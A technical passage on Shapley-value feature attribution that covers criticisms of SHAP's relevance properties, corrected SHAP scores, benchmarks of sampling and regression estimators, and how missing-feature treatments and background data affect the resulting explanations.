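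A majority vote shows how demanding the relevance criterion is. Suppose a model accepts when at least two of three binary features are 1, and the input is (1, 1, 0). The Shapley values are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6. Features 1 and 2 alone guarantee acceptance, so feature 3 is irrelevant and its non-zero score counts as misleading, even though most people would find the score sensible because feature 3 counted against acceptance. Much of the 99.67 per cent may consist of harmless cases like this one. The wrong rankings are harder to justify, although the signs of the scores sometimes help explain them too. In the four-feature example, the positive score of feature 4 reflects that x4 = 1 counted in favour of acceptance, although the model rejected the input. But Létoffé and colleagues proved that for any number of features from four upwards, some functions give a relevant and an irrelevant feature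 scores of the same sign, so signs cannot always distinguish the two.

Huang and Marques-Silva reply that an irrelevant feature is never needed, either to keep a prediction or to change it. If changing a set of features can reverse the prediction, changing only relevant features from that set can too. This is true, but it leaves out features that must keep their values. The rejected input in their example would be accepted if x3 changed to 0, but only because x4 is 1. An applicant planning that change would want to know that x4 has to stay at 1.

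Their criticism is more convincing when a score of zero hides an effect. Feature 1 of the tree scores zero because its contributions of +1/4 and −1/4 cancel, and a user who sees only the zero will probably conclude that the feature did nothing. Software that samples orders of arrival already has both contributions, so it could report their spread next to the average to distinguish feature 1 from a feature the model ignores.

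NeurIPS rejected the *Refutation* paper in 2023, but *Communications of the ACM* later published a revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*, another paper with the same message, by Marques-Silva and Huang. In a passage that Létoffé and colleagues quote, Zezhen Dawn He and Yaron Shaposhnik accept that SHAP has limitations but defend it by pointing to its wide use and its contribution to discoveries in science, engineering and business. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity does not establish rigour. The discoveries are some evidence that SHAP scores give researchers useful leads to test, but much weaker evidence that a single explanation is reliable when nobody will check it.

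### From four features to large models

The main results treat all inputs as equally likely, which is rarely true of real data. For the tree, the zero score depends on this assumption more than the ranking does. If the features are independent and x2 = 1 with probability q, feature 1 scores exactly zero only when q = 1/2. Feature 2 still has the larger absolute score for any q below 3/4, whatever the probability that x1 = 1, provided it is less than 1. For any other q below 1, changing the tree's outputs can make feature 1's score zero again. Counterexamples therefore exist even when inputs are not equally likely, but the percentages in the enumeration depend on that assumption.

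Huang and Marques-Silva proved that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score in models with any number of features from four upwards. Their example extends directly to a 100-feature model that accepts an input if x100 = 1 and exactly one of the other 99 features is 0. For the all-ones input, feature 100 is irrelevant and scores about 0.01, while each relevant feature scores about −0.0001. The imbalance is far greater than with four features, but the model is very strange, since it accepts only about one random input in 10²⁸.

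The proofs show that such functions exist at every size, but not that they are common. For four features, the paper's lower bound guarantees only about 250 functions in which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score, whereas the enumeration found 65,320. For ten features, the bound covers about 2⁵¹² functions, a negligible share of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible. Even a full count would not show how often the problem occurs in trained models, because most Boolean functions of many features look like random noise, unlike trained models.

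The trees trained on data are better evidence, but all six data sets are artificial logic problems, such as a parity function and a multiplexer (a switch in which some features select which other feature to output). The share of inputs with a wrong ranking was 25 and 59 per cent for the two data sets with six features, 57 and 56 per cent for those with nine, and 3 and 32 per cent for those with ten, so it does not rise steadily with the number of features. These results are enough to show that exact scores cannot serve as a general test of relevance, but not to estimate the failure rate for a credit model with 300 features.

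### Corrected SHAP scores

The three researchers do not want to abandon Shapley values. They blame the value function and propose another:

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is a sufficient feature set}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They call the resulting Shapley values corrected SHAP scores. For the tree, v is 1 for the sets {1} and {1, 2} and 0 for all other sets, so feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. In the four-feature example, features 1, 2 and 3 score 1/3 each and feature 4 scores 0. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same kind of value function in 1954 to measure voting power, with winning coalitions in place of sufficient sets.

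Létoffé and colleagues proved that a corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores also do not depend on which numbers stand for the classes. But they are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counted against the outcome. In the majority vote, the scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the opposing vote gets the same 0 as a feature the model never uses.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, estimate the scores with a program called nuSHAP, which uses permutation sampling:

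1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Add the features one at a time, and find the one that first makes the coalition sufficient.
3. Add 1 to that feature's count.
4. After many orders, divide each count by the number of orders.

An irrelevant feature never completes a sufficient set, so its estimate is exactly zero for any sample. A relevant feature can also have an estimate of zero if it rarely completes one.

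The sampling itself is manageable for large d. Each contribution is 0 or 1, so Hoeffding's inequality requires a quarter as many orders as before. For 100 features, about 41,000 orders keep every estimate within 0.01 of its exact value with 95 per cent confidence. A sufficient coalition stays sufficient as features are added, so a program could find the deciding feature in each order by binary search, which takes about seven checks for 100 features and ten for 1,000.

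The difficulty is checking whether a set of features is sufficient. This is fast for some models, such as decision trees, but can be extremely slow for large neural networks (see "Rules with guaranteed precision"). Computing exact corrected scores is harder still. Létoffé and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even for deterministic, decomposable circuits, for which ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time.

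nuSHAP therefore checks sufficiency against a sample of inputs instead of the model. A set passes if every sampled row with a different prediction also differs from the input on at least one feature in the set. One check takes time proportional to the number of features times the number of rows. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting explanations are accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model.

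This can undo the correction. Suppose the sample for the two-feature tree contains (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), but not (0, 1). The only row with a different output is (0, 0), and either x1 = 1 or x2 = 1 rules it out. Each feature then scores 1/2, although feature 2 is irrelevant to the model. With hundreds of features, any sample leaves out nearly all possible inputs. If the features were independent coin flips, 15 features chosen at random would rule out all of 3,000 rows with a different output about nine times in ten, however many features the model needs.

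Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on 11 data sets, using 50 inputs for each tabular data set and 20 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and here gives most weight to the top three features. The table shows five of the data sets.

| Data set | Features (d) | Rows in sample | Mean overlap | SHAP time (s) | nuSHAP time (s) |
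|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 955 | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| adult | 14 | 68,046 | 0.37 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| spambase | 57 | 13,654 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| clean1 | 166 | 3,930 | 0.12 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| MNIST | 784 | 2,930 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

nuSHAP worked from the samples that SHAP had drawn, so these times do not show what it would cost to run on its own. Marques-Silva and colleagues take the low overlap as further evidence that SHAP's rankings mislead. That conclusion assumes that nuSHAP's rankings are right, which is least certain for MNIST, where fewer than 3,000 rows stand in for every possible setting of 784 pixels. Some disagreement is also expected because the value functions differ, and this comparison cannot separate it from the effects of a thin sample.

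## Benchmarks against exact Shapley values

Nobody could check nuSHAP's rankings on MNIST, because the correct rankings were unknown. For ordinary Shapley values, researchers can choose a model whose exact scores they can compute, run each estimator on it with m evaluations, and compare the estimates with the exact scores. With up to about 20 features, they can enumerate every coalition for any model, including a neural network. With more features, they mostly use tree ensembles, because TreeSHAP can compute their exact scores. The estimators being tested still get only the values v(S), as they would for any other model.

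A common measure is the relative squared error, the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared exact scores. In the running example, f = 2·x1 + x2·x3·x4, averaging over one order of arrival and its reverse can give scores of 2, 1/2, 0 and 1/2 instead of the exact 2, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The squared errors sum to 1/6 and the squared exact scores to 13/3, so the relative squared error is 0.038. This looks small, even though feature 3 gets a score of zero and removing it would lower the output by 1.

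### KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP

Musco and Witter trained XGBoost models of 100 trees, each at most four levels deep, on eight data sets from the SHAP library. They compared three estimators over 100 runs each. Plain KernelSHAP draws coalitions one at a time, with replacement. The optimised version in the SHAP library pairs each coalition with its complement and avoids drawing the same coalition twice. Leverage SHAP also does both, but gives every coalition size the same total probability. The table shows the median relative squared error on six of the data sets, with ten evaluations per feature (m = 10d).

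| Data set | Features (d) | Plain KernelSHAP | Optimised KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 0.018 | 0.0021 | 0.0001 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.024 | 0.0037 | 0.0010 |
| Correlated | 60 | 0.041 | 0.0085 | 0.0048 |
| Independent | 60 | 0.021 | 0.0046 | 0.0023 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.038 | 0.0041 | 0.0023 |
| Communities | 101 | 0.088 | 0.016 | 0.009 |

Most of Leverage SHAP's improvement over plain KernelSHAP comes from pairing. When Musco and Witter switched the method's components on and off, pairing cut the error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size. Avoiding repeats typically halved the error with few features but made little difference with many, since random draws from 2¹⁰¹ coalitions almost never repeat.

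Errors also varied widely around the median. On Communities, a quarter of the optimised KernelSHAP runs had an error above 0.030, nearly twice the median.

### What these errors do to a ranking

The square root of 0.016 is about 0.13, so the total error on Communities is typically 13 per cent of the norm of the scores (the square root of the sum of their squares). Spread evenly over 101 features, this is about 1.3 per cent of the norm per feature. That would hardly matter if all 101 scores were equally large, because each would be 10 per cent of the norm. But most explanations have a few large scores and many small ones, so the same error can scramble the order.

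Suppose the largest score is 1 and each later score is 10 per cent smaller than the one before. The norm is then 2.29, and the optimised version's typical error is 0.029 per feature. The next table gives the chance that an estimate puts two neighbouring features in the wrong order, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread for every feature.

| Neighbours in the exact ranking | Gap between scores | Plain KernelSHAP | Optimised KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
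|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 0.100 | 15% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5th and 6th | 0.066 | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| 10th and 11th | 0.039 | 34% | 17% | 10% |
| 20th and 21st | 0.014 | 44% | 37% | 33% |

With the optimised version, the first few ranks are fairly reliable, but the order beyond the 20th is mostly noise. The signs of the scores are more reliable than their order. The 30th score would have the wrong sign about 5 per cent of the time, and the 40th about 29 per cent.

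For regression estimators, it is reasonable to treat errors as roughly equal across features, because the part of v that the additive surrogate doesn't fit adds noise to every score, even for features the model never uses. Permutation sampling, by contrast, always gives an unused feature a score of exactly zero, so its errors are in the scores of features that interact.

More evaluations reduce the error slowly, since the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to m. SHAP's default budget for 101 features is 2,250 evaluations, a little over twice the budget in this test, so it should roughly halve the squared error. Raising Leverage SHAP's budget from 10d to 100d would cut the chance of reversing the order of the 20th and 21st features from 33 to about 8 per cent.

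### RegressionMSR

A surrogate that fits v more closely leaves less noise. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, replaced the additive surrogate with boosted trees. MSR stands for maximum sample reuse, because every evaluation contributes to the score of every feature. The method works as follows:

1. Evaluate v on a sample of coalitions.
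2. Train a tree ensemble to predict v(S) from the mask.
3. Compute the ensemble's own Shapley values exactly.
4. Take the residuals, v(S) minus the ensemble's prediction, and estimate their Shapley values with a weighted average over the sample.
5. Add the two sets of scores.

This works because Shapley values are linear, so the scores of v are the scores of the ensemble plus the scores of the residual. Suppose the trees in the running example learn 2·x1 but miss the product. Their exact scores are 2, 0, 0 and 0. The residual is x2·x3·x4, and step 4 estimates its Shapley values, which are 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. A bad surrogate therefore makes the result noisier but doesn't stop it from converging to the exact values.

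Trees overfit the coalitions they are trained on. The residuals on those coalitions are too small, so the correction is too weak and the estimate stays too close to the ensemble's scores. To prevent this, Witter and colleagues split the sample into ten parts, train on nine and compute the correction on the tenth. They repeat this for each part and average the results, which makes the estimates unbiased. In tests on eight data sets with 14 ways of weighting coalition sizes, splitting the sample gave lower error in 90 of the 112 combinations. Without splitting, the error was typically 1.8 times as large, but the program ran 2.6 to 9.9 times as fast.

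With m = 40d, the mean relative squared error over the eight data sets was 0.00014 for RegressionMSR with trees, 0.00046 for Leverage SHAP, 0.00088 for KernelSHAP and 0.0015 for permutation sampling. With small budgets, KernelSHAP is more accurate than RegressionMSR with trees, because the trees have too little data to learn from.

All these figures depend heavily on the model being explained. On Communities, Leverage SHAP's median error was 0.00006 in this test, about 140 times smaller than in the earlier one. The larger budget should account for a factor of about four. Most of the rest probably comes from the model, which was a random forest in this test and an XGBoost ensemble in the earlier one. An error figure from a published benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the error on another model, even with the same data set and estimator. The ranking of the estimators is more likely to stay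 the same across models.

### OddSHAP

PolySHAP, described earlier, adds interactions to the regression but soon has too many terms to fit. OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, keeps only the interactions that look promising. It relies on Shapley values depending only on the odd part of v, the part that changes sign when a coalition is swapped for its complement.

To separate this part, OddSHAP writes v as a sum of Fourier terms, one for each group of features T. A term equals 1 if the coalition contains an even number of T's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. Swapping a coalition for its complement reverses the term's sign only if T has an odd number of members. OddSHAP can therefore ignore every group of even size.

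The product x2·x3·x4 is a sum of eight Fourier terms. Four belong to groups with an odd number of features, {2}, {3}, {4} and {2, 3, 4}, and each has a coefficient of −1/8. To get a feature's Shapley value, OddSHAP divides the coefficient of each odd-sized group containing the feature by the group's size, adds the results and multiplies by −2. For feature 2 this gives 2 × (1/8 + 1/24) = 1/3, the correct value.

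OddSHAP samples coalitions in pairs, fits boosted trees to them, and selects the odd-sized groups of features with the largest coefficients in the trees. It then fits a regression with about m/10 terms, covering every single feature and the selected groups. With 101 features and 11,126 evaluations, the regression can include 1,012 interactions, while there are 166,650 possible groups of three features alone. As with PolySHAP, a poor selection reduces accuracy, but the estimates still converge. If m is below 10d, there are too few evaluations for the regression, and OddSHAP returns the Shapley values of the trees, which may never converge.

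Fumagalli and colleagues tested OddSHAP on 30 predictions from each of eight models, with m near 100d. DistilBERT is a language model that rates film reviews, ViT16 is an image model, and the other six are XGBoost ensembles. Crime is another name for the Communities data. The table gives each method's mean squared error divided by OddSHAP's, so a figure below 1 means that the method had a lower error than OddSHAP.

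| Test | d | m | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 1,440 | 13 | 1.7 | 0.67 |
| Estate | 15 | 1,722 | 10,000 | 670 | 25 |
| ViT16 | 16 | 1,705 | 9 | 2.7 | 0.77 |
| Cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 26 | 7.6 | 71 |
| Independent | 60 | 5,521 | 81 | 16 | 6.1 |
| Correlated | 60 | 5,521 | 23 | 4.0 | 12 |
| NHANES | 79 | 5,864 | 60 | 11 | 4.1 |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 21 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

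OddSHAP was less accurate than RegressionMSR on both neural networks. On Estate, PolySHAP with every third-order term had 0.63 times OddSHAP's error. With 15 features there are only 455 third-order terms, so selecting among them saves little.

OddSHAP's remaining loss was on Cancer, where a method called FFD-RD had 0.15 times its error. FFD-RD evaluates a fixed set of coalitions and assumes that there are no interactions among five or more features. This assumption suits tree ensembles but not neural networks. On DistilBERT and ViT16, FFD-RD's error was 35 and 41 times OddSHAP's. Fumagalli and colleagues confirmed that interactions among five or more features are strong in those two models and negligible in the trees.

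They also varied the number of interactions at a fixed budget of 10,000 evaluations. Selecting roughly 1,000 interactions cut the error to at most a sixth of Leverage SHAP's on every model they reported. Adding too many made the estimates worse because the regression began to fit noise. Unpaired sampling was less accurate than paired sampling on every data set in this test.

### Choosing coalitions adaptively

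All the estimators described so far choose coalitions without using what earlier evaluations showed about particular features. If 90 of 100 features turn out to have no effect, these estimators keep evaluating coalitions that differ mainly in those 90. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing each coalition based on earlier results.

ShaplEIG fits a Gaussian process to the coalitions evaluated so far. The process assumes that similar coalitions have similar values, and it learns how much each feature contributes to the difference between coalitions. If adding or removing a feature has rarely changed v, the process treats two coalitions that differ only in that feature as near-duplicates. The fitted process estimates every Shapley value and the remaining uncertainty. ShaplEIG then evaluates the coalition with the largest expected reduction in this uncertainty.

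Choosing coalitions specifically to estimate the Shapley values matters. The simpler strategy of evaluating the coalition whose own value is most uncertain often did worse in the experiments than choosing at random. Evaluating such a coalition may give little information about the others, and a Shapley value is an average over all coalitions.

Rundel and colleagues tested ShaplEIG on 15 problems with 8 to 101 features or other players, using at most 512 evaluations. Only six of the problems were local explanations. The other nine involved dividing credit for a model's accuracy among its features, training data or settings, where one evaluation can mean retraining a model. ShaplEIG was the most accurate method or tied for it almost throughout. But it repeatedly refits the process and searches for the next coalition, and a run of 2,048 evaluations could take up to 23 hours, which is acceptable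 only if each evaluation is itself very slow.

ShapleyOG, which Rundel and colleagues presented in November 2026, still chooses coalitions adaptively but runs much faster. It evaluates coalitions in pairs and models only the odd part of v, which halves the number of data points in the Gaussian process. It relearns the importance of each feature only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two, and makes quick updates in between. These and other changes made it 233 to 1,634 times as fast as ShaplEIG, with about the same accuracy on average. On the Crime data, the time spent on everything except evaluating v fell from 18 hours to under a minute.

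The November tests covered 15 models with 13 to 111 features, including image and language models, and budgets from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget and matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the evaluations. It ranked first in every test with 64 or more features. It lost only on models with at most 20 features, such as a language model with 14, where it typically came second or third. Rundel and colleagues do not know which properties of those models caused the losses.

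Comparing methods by their number of evaluations favours a method that takes a long time to choose them, so Rundel and colleagues also compared the methods at equal total computing time. If one evaluation takes 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner than ShapleyOG. If it takes 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG is more accurate than every competitor for the same total time. ShapleyOG's own calculations take less than a minute for 1,024 evaluations, even with 111 features, but about 15 minutes for 8,192 evaluations on the larger models.

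Even a model that runs in a millisecond can take a tenth of a second per evaluation, because marginal removal with 100 background rows requires 100 model runs for each value v(S). For a small, fast model with a single baseline, OddSHAP is the better choice if m is well above 10d, and Leverage SHAP is a simple option for smaller m.

### Why SHAP matched the exact order in only 3.53 per cent of cases

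These results seem to conflict with a test in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the public SHAP software with exact Shapley values for every possible input to the previous section's six small decision trees, which have 6 to 10 features. SHAP's values never matched the exact ones. It put the features in the right order for 113 of 3,200 inputs, or 3.53 per cent. For about 70 per cent of inputs, it put more than four pairs of features in the wrong order, and for about 30 per cent, more than eight. Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that SHAP is a flawed tool for measuring feature importance.

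Sampling too few coalitions is very unlikely to be the reason, because the default budget of SHAP's kernel explainer covers every coalition when a model has at most ten features. Huang and Marques-Silva do not state which SHAP explainer they used, how many background rows they gave it or how they treated ties, so the causes have to be inferred.

The background rows are the most likely one. The exact scores averaged over all possible inputs, with equal weight, while SHAP worked from a random sample of inputs. Take a model that adds up its features, each 0 or 1, and an input of all ones. Every exact score is 1/2. Under marginal removal, SHAP's score for a feature is 1 minus that feature's average in the background. With 100 random rows this average has a standard error of 0.05, so the scores might come out as 0.47, 0.52 and so on, even after full enumeration of the coalitions. If two exact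 scores differ by 0.03, a background of 100 rows would reverse them about a third of the time. This would also explain why the numbers never matched. (The section "Missing features, correlated features and background data" covers this source of error.)

Ties also make the order of features harder to get right. One of the six data sets comes from the rule "at least three of these seven features are 1", with three further features that are irrelevant. If a model followed the rule exactly, the features of any input would have at most three different scores, so at least 12 of the 45 pairs of features would be tied. Any small error, even rounding, would then decide the order of the tied features. The trained trees did not follow the rules perfectly, so some ties may have become tiny gaps, which are just as easy to reverse. SHAP never got the full order right on this data set.

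Library settings could matter as well. If the software used path-dependent TreeSHAP, it computed exact scores for a different value function. Ranking by signed scores also gives a different order from ranking by absolute scores.

Matching the entire feature order is a demanding test. Ten features form 45 pairs, and if each pair had a 95 per cent chance of being ordered correctly, independently of the others, all 45 would be correct only about 10 per cent of the time. On one data set with nine features, SHAP put at most four of the 36 pairs in the wrong order for 88 per cent of inputs, but matched the full order for only 12 per cent. On another, with six features, it matched the full order for 50 of the 64 inputs.

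So the 3.53 per cent figure is consistent with the benchmarks. Musco and Witter gave the estimators and the exact algorithm the same v, so they measured only estimation error. Huang and Marques-Silva measured estimation error together with every difference in how the two programs defined or estimated v. Their comparison is closer to what a user experiences, and it is a fair warning that a full ranking can be wrong even with very few features, but it is weak evidence about the estimators themselves. With ten features, using all 1,024 possible inputs as the background would have removed the sampling error from v. This would have taken about a million model runs per explanation, which is quick for a small tree.

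### Limits of the benchmarks

Exact scores for more than about 20 features nearly always come from tree ensembles, which are unusually easy to explain. At most four features can interact along any path of a four-level tree, so none of Musco and Witter's models has an interaction order above four. Trees also favor estimators that use tree surrogates. That advantage doesn't fully explain the results, because RegressionMSR also had the lowest error on DistilBERT and ViT16, and Witter and colleagues used neural networks for all their data sets with fewer than 30 features. But there are no exact scores to compare with for a neural network with 100 features, and good results on trees may not carry over, since FFD-RD excelled on trees and then did badly on a neural network.

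The tests with exact scores in these comparisons were also limited to 111 features or fewer. Rundel and colleagues measured ShapleyOG's speed on a model with 1,024 features, but they leave open whether its accuracy advantage persists at that size.

Squared error is a poor guide to the mistakes that users notice, because it depends mostly on the total size of the errors. A method can score well while reversing the signs of many small attributions, or while getting one important feature badly wrong, as in the example at the start of this section. Averaging over many predictions can also hide large errors on single predictions, and a user usually has just one prediction to explain. Someone who needs the top five features can test for this by training a tree ensemble on the same data, computing its exact Shapley values, and counting how often the chosen estimator finds the right five at the planned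 budget. If the estimator often fails on the trees, there is little reason to trust it on a neural network, but success on the trees is much weaker evidence that it will work on the network.

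## Missing features, correlated features and background data

The benchmarks of estimators gave each method the same v as the exact algorithm, but in practice users must choose how to define v(S) and usually have to estimate it.

For an input x, the three treatments of missing features correspond to three value functions:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S}),\qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

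Here x_S holds the actual values of the features in S, S̄ is the set of missing features, b is the fixed baseline and X is a random row of data. Many papers call marginal removal "interventional", because it sets some features to chosen values without adjusting the others to match.

### Two nearly identical features

Suppose x1 and x2 are a person's weight on two different scales. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.99. Model A outputs x1 and ignores x2. The input to explain is x1 = x2 = 2.

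Under marginal removal, v is 2 if feature 1 is present and 0 otherwise, so feature 1 scores 2 and feature 2 scores 0. Under conditional removal, knowing that x2 = 2 raises the expected value of x1 to 1.98. Feature 1 then adds 2 if it is added first but only 0.02 if it is added second, so it scores the average, 1.01. Feature 2 scores 0.99, although the model never uses it.

Model B outputs x1 + x2·(x1 − x2). The two scales nearly always agree, so the extra term is small on real data. The two models' outputs typically differ by about 0.14, while Model A's output has a standard deviation of 1.

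| Treatment of missing features | Model A, features 1 and 2 | Model B, features 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 2, 0 | 4, −2 |
| Marginal | 2, 0 | 3.5, −1.5 |
| Conditional | 1.01, 0.99 | 1.04, 0.97 |

The two models make similar predictions for real people. Conditional removal gives them nearly the same explanation, but baseline and marginal removal give them very different ones.

### Inputs unlike the training data

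The large scores for Model B come from inputs that almost never occur. The gap between the two scales exceeds 0.5 in about one in 2,500 real rows, but when marginal removal keeps x1 at 2 and draws x2 from the data, it exceeds 0.5 in 94 per cent of the altered rows. The training data contain almost no information about what the model should output for such rows, so its behaviour on them depends largely on arbitrary details of how it was fitted.

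Strongly correlated features are common in real data. A popular test data set describes abalones, a kind of sea snail, by their shell measurements and weights, and every pair of its continuous features has a correlation above 0.775. Marginal removal can give an abalone the shell length of a large animal and the weight of a tiny one. Baseline removal creates similar combinations unless the baseline values happen to fit the features that were kept.

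### Why conditional averages are hard to estimate

Conditional removal avoids implausible inputs, but it needs a separate distribution for every coalition. The obvious approach, averaging the model's output over the training rows that match the input on the known features, requires enough matching rows. Suppose there are 10,000 rows of independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. About 312 rows match on five known features, about 10 match on ten, and usually none match on 20. Correlation increases the number of matches, but rows with continuous features rarely match exactly on even one feature.

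Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, relaxed the matching by weighting each training row by its closeness to the input on the known features. Narrow weighting gives noisy estimates because it relies on a few rows, while wide weighting includes rows that barely resemble the input and, in the limit, becomes marginal removal. They found that the method worked very well for coalitions of up to about three features, but that assuming a normal distribution was more accurate for larger ones.

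Other methods make up for the shortage of rows by making assumptions. A Gaussian copula keeps each feature's own distribution but assumes that the features depend on one another as normal variables do. A neural network can learn to fill in missing features from known ones. Regressing the model's output on the features in S estimates v(S) without modeling the features' distribution, because the conditional average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error. A separate regression for every coalition requires 254 fits for eight features and 16,382 for 14.

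### Simulations with known conditional distributions

Researchers can test these methods on simulated data, where they know the true conditional distributions. Aas and colleagues explained 1,000 predictions in each experiment and evaluated every coalition, so all the error came from estimating v. For a linear model with three normally distributed features, KernelSHAP with its usual marginal removal was less accurate than every conditional method once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

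They also tested an XGBoost model with ten skewed features with many extreme values. The mean absolute error per score was 1.18 for marginal removal, 0.38 for the normal distribution, 0.31 for weighted rows and 0.20 for the last two combined. Path-dependent TreeSHAP also had an error of 1.18, so its value function was a poor substitute for the conditional average.

*Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (2021) extended such tests to 250 features. The features were skewed and moderately dependent, and the model was a random forest of 500 trees. Above ten features, the true and estimated scores used the same 1,000 sampled coalitions, so the errors in the table still come from estimating v. The table gives the mean absolute error per score. Errors are comparable only within a row, because each row has a different model.

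| Features (d) | Training rows | Marginal removal | Weighted rows | Normal distribution | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.116 | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| 25 | 5,000 | 0.109 | 0.067 | 0.036 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.171 | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.248 | 0.236 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 0.877 | 1.009 | 0.166 | 0.147 |

Weighting similar rows cut the error by nearly three quarters with ten features but by only 5 per cent with 100, and with 250 the error was larger than when the correlations were ignored. Using a normal distribution worked much better with many features, even though the data were not normal. So conditional estimation can work with hundreds of features if a simple distribution fits the data reasonably well, but such a fit is far from guaranteed outside a simulation.

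The neural network's accuracy depended on how it was trained. For 25 or more features, the table shows a version trained only on the coalitions used in the explanation. The standard version hides each feature with probability 1/2, so with 250 features it trains almost entirely on coalitions of about 125, and its error was 0.689. The better version also needed a lot of data. With 10,000 training rows instead of 25,000, its error at 250 features was 0.184, compared with 0.147 for the copula. Explaining 100 predictions with the larger training set took about ten hours of processor time, mostly to train the network.

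Modelling correlations can also increase error when the features are independent. In a test with four features and 1,000 training rows, the error for independent features was 0.029 with marginal removal and 0.077 with the network. At a correlation of 0.5, the errors were 0.354 with marginal removal and 0.079 with the network.

In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), Olsen, Glad and colleagues compared the main types of method on simulated data with eight features. Methods that assumed the correct feature distribution generally gave the most accurate scores. When the distribution is unknown, they recommend either a method that learns to generate the missing features or a regression of the same type as the model being explained, such as trees for a tree ensemble.

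Nobody knows the true scores for real data, so the researchers measured the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the estimated v(S). The lowest achievable gap is unknown, so this measure can rank methods but cannot show how accurate the best one is. On the abalone data, which has seven features, the gap was 8.68 for marginal removal and 1.17 for the best methods. On census income data, whose continuous features are almost uncorrelated, it was 0.041 for marginal removal and 0.026 for the best methods.

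The best method on the census data fitted a separate boosted-tree regression for each coalition of the 14 features, which took 35 days of processor time. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) replaced these regressions with TabPFN, a neural network trained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. TabPFN takes a table of examples as part of its input and makes predictions without further training. It scored 0.029 on the census data after about 11 hours on a graphics processor, and had the best score on the abalone data, 1.135. It still needs a separate run for every coalition, and neither of these comparisons went beyond 14 features. Using one TabPFN model for all coalitions would scale better, but it was generally less accurate.

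All of these studies measure error against conditional Shapley values. The error reported for marginal removal therefore includes the difference between the two definitions, which is not a mistake for someone who wants marginal scores.

### How many background rows are enough

Marginal removal has its own estimation problem, because the software averages over a limited number of background rows. In the running example, f = 2·x1 + x2·x3·x4, with an input of all ones and features that are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the exact score of feature 1 is 1. If x1 happens to be 1 in 57 of 100 background rows, feature 1 instead scores 2 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.86, however many orders of arrival the estimator samples. Rerunning the estimator on the same rows gives 0.86 every time, so comparing those runs does not reveal the error.

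The exact score of feature 2 is 7/24, or about 0.29. The choice of orders and the choice of background rows both add error to its estimate, and the next table gives the combined standard error.

| Sampled orders | 100 background rows | 1,000 background rows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.011 |

With 100 background rows, going from 1,000 to 10,000 orders makes no visible difference. Sampling 100 orders with 1,000 rows takes 500,000 model runs, the same as sampling 1,000 orders with 100 rows, but has little more than half the error. If a new row is drawn for every order, the same number of runs covers 100,000 orders and the standard error falls to about 0.0014, provided the rows come from a large enough data set.

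Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured how background size affects the attribution scores of a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care from 21 variables. They drew 100 different backgrounds at each of several sizes. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 rows cut the variance of a typical variable's scores by a factor of about 13, roughly the factor of ten expected from averaging over ten times as many rows.

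They also ranked the variables by their total absolute scores over 13,476 patients. The top and bottom quarters of the ranking were more stable than the middle, but the exact order still changed from one 1,000-row background to another. Averaging over thousands of patients does not remove this variation, because every patient's scores depend on the same background. The study covers one data set and one network.

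In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), Hwang, Lee and colleagues used 100 background rows, the size widely used in SHAP's documentation. In one example, two runs explaining the same confident credit rejection had none of their top three features in common. That data set has 16 features and the explainer evaluated at most 1,024 coalitions, so some of the difference may come from coalition sampling. Their two largest data sets had only eight and ten features, so 1,024 evaluations could cover every coalition. On those data sets, changing the background generally altered the explanations more than retraining the model did.

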